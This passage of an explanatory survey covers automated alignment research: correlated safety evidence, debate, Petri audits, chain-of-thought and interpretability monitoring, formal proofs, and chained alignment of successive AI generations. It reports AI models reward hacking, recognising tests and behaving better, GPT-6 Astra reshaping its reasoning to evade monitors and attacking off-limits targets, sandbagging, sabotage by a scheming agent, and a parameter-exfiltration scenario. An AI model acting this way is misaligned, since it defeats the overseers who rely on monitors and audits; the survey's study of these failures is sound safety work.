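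Splitting the studies between two assumptions, or testing the original assumption better, would reduce the risk much more than adding studies of the same kind. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each assumption with its own 10% chance of being false, the remaining risk would be about 0.27%. If researchers tested the original assumption well enough to lower its chance of being false from 10% to 1%, the risk would be about 0.25%.

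Both require somebody to notice the assumption. Real dependencies can be hard to find, and some appear only in groups of three or more studies. For example, suppose one coin toss decides whether the first study is wrong, another decides whether the second is wrong, and the third study is wrong whenever exactly one of the first two is. Any two of the studies look independent, yet the first two together determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If many studies assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training (*gradient hacking*) and the next model learns to do so, they all fail at once.

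One existing tool for this problem is the *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of how claims and pieces of evidence depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Bowkis and colleagues note that safety-case specialists have proposed using these networks to map dependencies. With a network, assessors would have to enter the shared assumption once instead of implicitly relying on it ten times, but the network can include only dependencies that somebody has thought of.

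The assessment could also rely on a few important papers, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture the findings of the whole body of research. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and its accuracy would be the score. People would have less to read and fewer results to combine. But even studies that led to perfect predictions would reproduce any mistake the original conclusions shared.

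### Carlsmith's case for experiments

Carlsmith's essay came out a year before the paper, but it contains a reply to much of the paper's argument. He considers a lot of alignment research normal science, and he thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science because experiments and mathematics constrain their ideas. Alignment researchers also have unusually good access to what they study. A neuroscientist can observe and alter a living brain only in limited ways, while an alignment researcher can inspect and change a model's internal workings directly and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

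Carlsmith proposes automating this experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. He distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective who hears a detailed alibi does both when he checks whether the story is consistent and considers whether this suspect could have invented it. When people cannot judge an agent's research well, they can study the agent instead. For example, if they can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train a model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones, which gives them evidence about how it will do on the hard ones.

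He suggests several other experiments that automated researchers could run in large numbers:

- keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them;
- plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, and see whether AI assistance helps people who had missed them;
- ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends;
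- build a simulated society and have models predict what will happen in it, so that there is a known answer even for a kind of futurism.

Carlsmith also expects companies to develop methods that should help with alignment, because those that want AI systems to design products or cure diseases will need to evaluate work that has no simple score. He concedes that these methods may arrive too late and that mistakes in other fields do less harm. A laboratory whose training run fails can try again, but it may not get another chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

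### Which premise is in dispute

Carlsmith agrees that making a safety case is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into one accurate estimate, though he adds that this is also true of safety cases for nuclear power and aircraft. He also agrees that people are poor at evaluating conceptual research, but he doubts that the errors have to stay hidden. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP, a system that safely matches the best human alignment researchers, without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test. He thinks people might be able to do most of the remaining conceptual work without much AI help.

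Carlsmith also weakens the premise about deployment by pointing out that the developers of an alignment MVP may not yet depend on its good intentions for their safety. If they can contain it, a mistaken assessment need not be catastrophic, and they can learn from the mistake as other scientists do. This reply works for an early system that people can still control, but not for a superintelligence, the ultimate concern of Bowkis and colleagues.

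*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* similarly argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields, though it accepts that the value of safety research is harder to verify.

For systems beyond human control, the dispute is mainly about generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues agree that training agents on tasks people can check might prepare them for tasks people cannot check, but they doubt that anyone could confirm it. For example, developers who want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests do not measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict their results very well and still be unable to design a better test.

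The ten-failures study by Chen and colleagues partly supports both sides. Methods that agents developed on a single benchmark often failed on others, so a good score can be misleading. But the researchers could discover this with an ordinary experiment because they had other benchmarks to try.

Carlsmith's proposed tests would be attempts to check the assumption shared by the ten studies in the calculation, which is far more useful than adding an eleventh. They could lower the remaining risk considerably if the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* identifies this resemblance as a likely source of disagreement. People who expect AI systems to improve gradually tend to think that lessons from one system will apply to the next. The resemblance is least certain for the first system that could cause a catastrophe and get away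 with it, since no earlier system will have been in that position.

### Whether human-only research would be safer

Most of the argument also applies to human researchers. They would still have to produce a safety assessment, rely on indirect measurements and combine evidence that shares assumptions. The calculation gives 2.4% whoever carried out the ten studies.

Human experts also disagree about what good alignment research is. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, who complains that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the more optimistic researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky considers both of them honest. If the field cannot settle a dispute between two honest people, it would lack a reliable way to judge conceptual work even without AI agents.

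Human research has some advantages. Colleagues usually have good reason to think that a human scientist is trying to get the right answer, which partly makes up for weaknesses in their review of the work. Separate human groups are also likely to make more varied mistakes than copies of one model, although researchers in a small field share many methods and assumptions.

Whether human-only research would be safer overall depends on whether the laboratory would delay deployment for it. A laboratory that gave its human researchers as long as they needed would avoid the extra problems of AI research but finish later. If it would deploy the next system on the same date either way, human-only research would produce less evidence and fewer tests of shared assumptions. The five reasons would then have to outweigh that loss, and nobody has shown that they do.

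### Experiments that could help decide

To find out how often errors escape review, researchers need tasks that are hard for the reviewers but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is work that a specialist can judge easily but a non-specialist cannot, with the specialist's verdict serving as the known answer. The other is research that people finished after the agent's training cutoff.

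They propose several experiments with such tasks:

- Give agents the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project, and compare how well they and human researchers carry it on.
- Ask agents to predict sets of events that tend to happen together, which tests whether they can combine correlated evidence.
- Train agents on different easy-to-check tasks, and measure which training best prepares them for research with known answers.
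- Have one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with the help of agents.
- Have non-specialists and agents solve completed research problems together, with different team structures and methods of review.

The exercise with hidden errors would show which kinds of mistake reviewers miss, but not how often agents make those mistakes without being asked to. The comparison with human research depends on that frequency.

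A more direct test would have teams of people and teams of agents each investigate the same research questions that have already been answered, without access to the answers. Each team would produce ten studies per question and a final probability, and reviewers who did not know which teams were human would assess the work. If the agents' probabilities were as well calibrated as the human teams', the five reasons would look less important. If the agents were much more overconfident after the same review, Bowkis and colleagues would have strong evidence for their comparison.

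Such a test would need many questions, because the errors that matter are rare. If 2.4% of the favourable verdicts were wrong, as in the calculation, a set of 100 would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one error, provided they did not all rest on the same assumption. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues used a similar design, but with only two questions and no overall probability to check.

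If the agents did well, that would support Carlsmith's view of the kind of research tested. It would be weaker evidence about systems more capable than any person because, according to Bowkis and colleagues, researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than themselves.

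## Using AI systems to check AI research

People who cannot judge a piece of research on their own may be able to judge it with help from other AI systems, an approach called *scalable oversight*. A second system can argue against the research, test the model it produced, or read the research agent's reasoning while it works. The second system may share the research agent's faults, so a laboratory needs separate evidence that these checks work. An AI system can also write a mathematical proof, which people can check without trusting the system.

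### Splitting a claim into steps

Three proposals from 2018 are meant to turn one hard judgement into several easier ones. In *iterated amplification*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, has copies of an AI system answer them, and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved system help with harder questions. In *recursive reward modelling*, by Jan Leike and colleagues, people train a system on a task they can judge, then use it to help them judge a harder one. In *debate*, by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model.

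Debate can let a judge settle a large claim by examining one disputed step. Suppose a research agent claims that a training method cannot make a model deceptive, and its argument has 1,024 steps, too many for the judge to read. The agent divides the argument in half and states what each half establishes. An opposing agent picks the half it considers wrong, the first agent divides that half again, and after ten rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. If the conclusion is false, at least one half contains an error in each round, so a competent opponent can trace the error to a single faulty step, which it could not do if every step were sound.

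In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier given only six pixels of each handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

Debate depends on an opponent who can find the error in a dishonest argument. A dishonest debater might divide an argument in such a complicated way that neither debater can tell which part is wrong. *Prover–estimator debate*, a theoretical version from 2025, is designed to make such arguments less useful, but the recent experiments with human and AI judges used simpler formats.

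### How accurate judges are after a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, debate helped more when the debaters had read a text the judge could not see than when the judge could see everything. Some of the early gains may have come from debaters quoting useful evidence, which is easier than exposing bad reasoning.

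Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI expert argued for one answer while the judge asked questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

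Debate corrected more people than it misled, but the judges were not very reliable. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates in this condition, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would have scored 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

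AI judges benefited less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels did not help, and copies of one model tended to follow the majority. Among judges in the minority on panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 16.5% of those with the right answer gave it up during discussion, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, 11.1% gave up the right answer and 27.8% corrected the wrong one. A laboratory that uses AI judges therefore has a good reason to mix models.

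Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the uneven results with AI judges. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good. The judge did much less checking when it had a critic's response, and summarised the objections as if they were evidence.

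Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a solution and one independent critique may be enough. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings, and they did not test it on tasks without a verifiable answer.

### Persuasion and training

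A system that earns rewards for winning debates may learn to persuade the judge by means other than good arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side put favourable information early, used logical fallacies, added jargon or wrote at greater length. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

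The experiment was too small to show which tricks work. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary trick would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater in training would search for the tricks that work best. Only one side used tricks in each debate, and the effect might be smaller if both did.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) later tested what happens when a model trains on debates. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward is an AI judge's approval, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy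 fell.

The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, whose reward rose with how often the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The model's accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which may matter more than the two extra points because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

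These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge in this way unless the rules prevent it. Their limits of up to 150 words worked for mathematics, but explaining the flaws in a long research paper may take more.

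### Claims that are only probable

Debate can settle a thousand-step argument by checking one step because the steps form a deduction, in which a false conclusion requires an error somewhere. But safety assessments consist largely of claims that are only probably true. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, and each has a 90% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the conclusion has a 35% chance of being true (0.9¹⁰). If they are either all true or all false, it has a 90% chance. If each claim is false in a different tenth of the possible cases, one of them is always false, so the conclusion is certainly false.

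A judge who examines one claim and confirms its 90% figure cannot tell which of these situations applies. An opponent could point out an assumption that the claims share, as in the earlier example of ten studies, and make that the disputed step, but the judge would still have to estimate how strongly each claim depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing protocol, including amplification and recursive reward modelling, combines such estimates satisfactorily.

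Some of the smaller questions are also hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a model organism shows about the next system. Splitting up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often this is true in alignment research.

### Automated behavioural audits

An audit tests the model that the research produced, so it can reveal a fault even if nobody has found the mistake in the research. Chen and colleagues used Petri in this way as a final test of their agents' methods. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains how the tool works:

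1. A person writes *seed instructions*, a short description of a scenario and of the behaviour to look for. In one example, an AI system in a hospital reads a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The system also has access to a file that controls the monitoring.
2. An *auditor* model plays the scenario out with the *target*, the model under test. It writes the user's messages and invents the tools and their results. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
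3. A *judge* model picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it on qualities such as deception and self-preservation.
4. People read the most interesting transcripts and revise the instructions.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

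The evidence on Petri's reliability is mixed. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes checks for safety scores that can't be compared with correct answers, and Petri's general score for "concerning" behaviour passed them. Differences between targets explained most of the variation in this score, while the choice of auditor and judge mattered little, and the results settled within ten repetitions. Like Petri's developers, the paper concludes that relative scores are informative but absolute scores are unstable.

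An AI auditor's scores can vary widely with the background material it receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) changed only this material and scored coding agents for reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10, with 20 audits for nearly every combination of auditor, target and material. Access to a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one auditor-target pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In the other two pairings, the score was already close to the minimum. Access to records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditor may simply have learned what sort of trap to set.

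A developer could therefore report a score of 1.7 or 6.1 for the same model. Even comparisons between models may depend on the set-up. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase made high sycophancy scores less likely for one target and more likely for the other, though Slater and colleagues do not treat results for individual pairings as established findings. Using the same set-up to compare a model before and after training, as Chen and colleagues did, is safer than relying on a single score. The choice of judge also matters. The three judges' scores agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges score models from their own family more favourably.

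Models can also recognise an audit and behave better than usual. Researchers measure an audit's realism by showing a model a simulated conversation and a real one and asking which is real. If the model cannot tell them apart, it should choose the simulation half the time. In work from Anthropic's fellows programme, the model chose the simulation only 4.6% of the time for ordinary reward-hacking audits, but 32.8% of the time when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code.

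The fellows found no significant change in how often the targets cheated in the more realistic audits. Slater and colleagues gave their auditors the same materials, and reward hacking fell in three of four pairings. A drop in reward hacking is hard to interpret because the target may behave better in realistic surroundings, or the auditor may have less freedom to invent a tempting situation when it has to work with existing code.

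Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added further measures to keep models from recognising tests, but newer models may be getting better at recognising them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A second model can monitor this text and the commands the first model runs, and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated their intentions openly, even writing "Let's hack". A monitor could reveal that a research agent made an odd choice of data deliberately, which might not be clear from the finished paper.

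This check became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by Gizmodo, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one test, OpenAI told models to change their written reasoning in specified ways. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model with this much control could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Astra sometimes wrote much less after learning that a monitor was present, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

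These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Inc. Russia reports that, in a later OpenAI study, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. The reasoning is still sometimes informative. When AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks, the model often identified off-limits targets in its reasoning and then attacked them anyway.

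Still, some OpenAI staff are worried. Tomek Korbak wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or evade monitors. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

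Part of the decline comes from developers' choices about model architecture and training methods, and from their wish to save computing power, according to Inc. Russia. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Fortune (2026) reports that experts are alarmed by Astra's reported use of a *looped* design, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work without writing anything down. They mainly fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people cannot follow the reasoning at all.

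### Reading internal activity

OpenAI is exploring monitors that read a model's internal activity, which would still work when the model writes nothing. Interpreting that activity takes skilled work, which researchers have begun to automate. In 2025 Anthropic tested an AI agent on a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model and use a tool that picks out meaningful patterns in the model's internal activity. A single agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

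That rate is high enough to help a human investigator, but far too low for people to be reassured when the system finds no hidden goal. The researchers also knew the hidden goal, so they could tell which attempts had succeeded. In a real investigation, people would have to decide whether a plausible account of a model's goals was true.

### Proofs that need no trusted author

A formal proof is the only one of the four checks that would work equally well if the proof's author were scheming. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes a statement and its proof in the language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the rules. This check is mechanical, even though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. People have to trust the kernel, which specialists can inspect, but they don't have to trust or even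 understand the system that found the proof.

AI systems have improved quickly at writing Lean proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean, after people translated the problems into Lean. In late 2026, Mowshowitz mentioned a claimed Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He had not yet examined the proof.

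Checking a claimed formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much easier than following its argument. Someone has to run the proof assistant's kernel on it. They also have to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the author has not added an extra assumption, because the kernel would also accept a proof of a subtly different statement.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose applying this approach to AI systems. Their scheme has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may instead be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

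Suppose a laboratory wants to be sure that a research agent cannot send its own parameters out of the building. It could place a small program, a gate, between the agent and the network, and prove that the gate never passes data to an unapproved address. But the world model used in the proof might include the network as the only way out. If the agent then persuaded an employee to carry the parameters home on a drive, they would leave the building even though the proof was correct.

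The gate's specification is easy to write, but nobody has a formal definition of harming people or of misleading a researcher, and a world model for such properties would have to cover how people react to what they read. AI systems could help write the specification and the world model, but deciding whether a specification captures what people care about is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. With a proof, the difficult judgement is about the specification and the world model instead of the agent's work. This helps when those are short enough for people to examine, as with the gate, but helps much less when they are as complicated as the research itself.

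### Why undecidability does not rule out proof

Some people object that computer science has shown such proofs to be impossible. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no safety checker can return the right answer for every AI system.

It is still possible to prove things about a particular program under the theorem. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only counts down from ten to zero will stop, even though no procedure can settle the same question for all programs. Engineers can also choose designs that make proofs easier. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, designed it to be verified and produced a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

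A laboratory could similarly require every agent that writes a safety-critical program to supply a proof with it, and reject any program that arrives without one. It would reject some safe programs because nobody had found a proof, but it would never accept one that violated the specification, provided that the kernel was sound. (Löb's theorem raises a separate difficulty, about systems that have to trust the proofs of their successors.)

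The size and structure of AI models are a greater practical obstacle to verifying them than undecidability is. A large language model has billions of parameters that nobody designed individually, and nobody knows how to prove that it is honest. The gate avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on what the agent does. For the same reason, the proof is no evidence about whether the agent's research is good.

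### What the checks ask of people

Each check reduces the amount of work that people have to examine, but leaves them with some decisions.

| Check | What people set up | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The question, the rules and a suitable mix of judges | The disputed step, and how uncertain claims combine |
| Behavioural audit | The scenarios and the scoring criteria | Whether the scenarios are realistic, and whether the AI judge's scores match the transcripts |
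| Monitoring | The behaviour to look for | Whether a flagged action is misconduct, and whether a clean record means anything |
| Formal proof | The specification and the world model | Whether these match what people want and how the world works |

Some of these checks need much more human attention than others. Once someone has checked a specification, they can accept any number of proofs that meet it, but an audit needs new scenarios as models change, and people have to read some of the transcripts each time.

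People also have to decide how much confidence the checks justify when combined. If a laboratory runs its critic, auditor and monitor on copies of one model, a single blind spot could weaken all three, much as one shared assumption weakened the ten studies. Using models from different developers would help, though they may still have been trained on much of the same text.

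## Each AI generation aligning the next

A laboratory that makes one AI system safe will soon have to do the same for a more capable one. Under Leike's plan, and most plans since, the system that people already trust helps to align the next one, which then helps to align its own successor. If this works, people only have to solve alignment for a system about as capable as they are. But a system with a hidden fault may pass it on to the next generation.

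### The chain

Bowkis and colleagues number the systems from zero. Agent 0 and human researchers develop methods for aligning Agent 1. They gather evidence on whether the methods worked and combine it into an overall safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, which then helps people study Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research with each generation.

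Agent 0 must not be scheming, and because there is no trusted predecessor to help check this, people have to establish it with tests they understand themselves. Occasional reward hacking by Agent 0 is tolerable, but if it is scheming, it could sabotage the research on Agent 1, and every later assessment would depend on sabotaged work.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that if Agent 1 is going to do alignment research, the laboratory's later assessments must also cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2. If nobody can, the process of each generation aligning the next would fail even if Agent 1 is honest.

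Each step up in capability must be small, so that the current agent can do the research needed to align the next one. Small steps also make evidence from one generation more likely to apply to the next. For example, an agent's good record on an honesty test is less reassuring about its successor if only the successor can recognise the test. A laboratory may also misjudge the size of a step, and would underestimate it if the new model deliberately underperformed. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* warns that poor capability tests, or a deceptive model, could deprive developers of the feedback they need.

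Taking smaller steps between AI generations means taking more of them. If a laboratory splits a step that has a 95% chance of success into two, each needs about a 97.5% chance for the overall chance to stay the same (0.975² ≈ 0.95). Splitting the step therefore helps only if each smaller step has less than about half the risk of the original. That might be the case when the danger is a sudden new ability that makes the old tests useless. Splitting would not help with a mistake that is equally likely in every assessment, however small the step.

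### Claude Sonnet 5 and an unfinished Opus 4.8

In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues had a strong model repair much weaker ones, but the chain requires weaker models to align stronger ones. The closest test of this so far is their trial with Claude Sonnet 5, which they asked to reduce all ten alignment failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model.

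Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not invent new training methods. The researchers scored each attempt with Petri, the automated auditing tool, using a formula that rewards broad improvement:

score = (share of the ten failures that improved) × (geometric mean of the gaps closed on those failures)

Training data that closed 80% of the gap on five failures and did nothing for the rest would score only 40%. The researchers also rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, or made it refuse harmless requests more often.

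Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, which it made from simple templates and public datasets. Chen and colleagues cite two published training pipelines for open models that used roughly 300,000 and over 1.4 million human or machine preference comparisons. Those pipelines had to shape a model's behaviour much more generally, so this does not show that 2,400 examples could replace them.

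The result is encouraging, but the step in capability between the two models was very small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. The trial therefore provides little information about what would happen with a larger gap.

People had also already given the early Opus 4.8 some supervised training with data relevant to alignment, though not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap that remained, and it might have done worse with a model without that supervised training.

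The comparison with 72% probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because the researchers used the same kind of audit to guide the search and to judge the result. In their experiments on single failures, they had reserved Petri for a final test. Here Sonnet 5 could adapt its data to the audit, and the researchers reported the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's own training presumably aimed at more than this audit measures. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

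The trial covered only part of what an agent in the chain has to do. Sonnet 5 improved its successor's behaviour but did not assess whether the successor was safe. People chose the failures, designed the audit and interpreted the scores. The repaired Opus 4.8 did not then align a third model. Researchers could test a longer chain with a series of open models of increasing size. They would plant a hidden fault in the first model and use a separate audit to check whether it reaches the last.

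### How errors compound

If each step in a chain has a 95% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 95% chance that all ten succeed, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of success.

The steps are probably not independent, because successive agents may share training data, methods and human supervisors. The table shows how the result changes if every step still has a 5% chance of failure before checking. In the last two rows, the laboratory repeats a step whenever a check catches a failure, and the check never raises a false alarm.

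| Assumption about the failures | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 60% |
| No two ever occur in the same chain | 50% |
| All have one shared cause, present from the start | 95% |
| Independent, and a check catches 80% of them | 90% |
| As above, but the check can never catch half of them | 73% |

The whole chain is more likely to succeed if failures share a cause than if they were independent. If one false assumption is behind every failure, the chain either goes wrong at the first step or not at all. But the later steps then provide no new evidence, much like additional studies that all rest on the same assumption.

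Errors shared by the research agent and the checking agent are harmful because they prevent correction. In the last two rows, the check catches 80% of the failures it can detect. If the checking agent overlooks the same kinds of failure as the research agent, it may be unable to detect half of them, and the chance of success falls from 90% to 73%. A laboratory therefore gains more from a checker whose mistakes differ from the research agent's than from one that is slightly better at catching the failures it can already detect.

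People may also discover a fault several generations later and go back to correct it. Suppose they can contain the first seven agents and would repair any faults in them before building the eighth. Then only the last three steps have to succeed the first time, and the chance of success is about 86% (0.95³). However, Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that failing on "the first really dangerous try" is fatal, because nobody would be left able to try again. People can learn from failures among the early agents, but they must learn enough before building one that could take control.

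The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that every step is equally risky. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with each generation, because better agents do better alignment research, the chance of completing all ten steps is about 90%. If it doubles with each generation, because more capable agents are harder to understand, the chance of completing even five steps is about 8%. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the work to become harder. More capable agents produce more complex research and have more ways to be misaligned, so people have more to test and find each test harder to judge. Nobody has measured whether the agents' skill at alignment research would improve fast enough to make up for this.

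### The circularity objection

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the chain would fail no matter how carefully a laboratory managed the steps. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*, that chapter answers, among other questions, whether people can "just direct AI to solve the problem".

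Critics argue that an AI system able to solve alignment would already have to be trustworthy. Human experts do not know how to align a superintelligence, so a system that could find the solution would have to be smarter than the best human researchers. But people could not reliably check such a system's work, and it might be able to deceive them. They would have to trust it, and they could justify that trust only if they had already solved alignment.

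Carlsmith reports two further arguments for why this system would be dangerous. Yudkowsky says that alignment research requires a good understanding of AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which would help a system escape human control. Soares broadly endorses the view that some kinds of research require the researcher to keep asking what they are trying to do and why. An AI system that asked itself this might conclude that it wants something different from what its developers intended, even if it had no hidden aim when the research began.

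Leike argues that an expert-level AI system could get further on alignment than human experts have. Once people have aligned such a system, he told AXRP, "you run that a lot". Many copies could do far more research than the field has done so far, even if no single copy were smarter than a human expert. Alignment may be unsolved partly because few people have worked on it, and not for long.

To answer the objection, Carlsmith needs his stronger claim, that an alignment MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. His point that it is no harder to build is not enough, because if the expert-level system were only slightly easier to align, people would have to do nearly all of the work before they got any help from it.

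Carlsmith defends the stronger claim by arguing that an expert-level researcher is much less powerful than a superintelligence and much less likely to have a way to take over. He also expects superintelligence to pose further problems that the first system's developers would not have to solve. On dangerous knowledge, he notes that today's models already learn about psychology and computer security from their training text. Keeping them away from alignment research would therefore remove only part of the risk.

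Both sides accept that nobody should rely on a superintelligence without good evidence that it is aligned. They disagree about whether AI systems will be able to make decisive progress on alignment before people lose the ability to check or contain them. Leike and Carlsmith expect a period in which a system can make that progress and people can still keep it safe, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such period. Carlsmith suggests that many critics do not object to using AI labour as such. Even the older idea of a "seed AI", which preserves its good aims as it improves itself, was a form of automated alignment research. The critics think that people would have to make much more progress on their own, before the first AI starts aligning its successor, than supporters of automation plan to.

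The chain weakens the objection by dividing the problem into steps. Agent 0 only has to help align Agent 1, which is slightly more capable than itself, rather than a superintelligence. The objection succeeds against a chain only if, however small the steps are, the research at some step becomes too hard for one agent to do or for people to check. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor supporters of the chain have shown whether such a step exists.

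The experiments so far provide little evidence on this, because no agent has reached the level in dispute. Agents have reduced known faults when people supplied the benchmarks, but in the shadow evaluations they answered open-ended research questions poorly. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, where he thinks people can see the results and verify that they are good. This exception is important because better tools for reading a model's internal activity would help people check the next agent in the chain.

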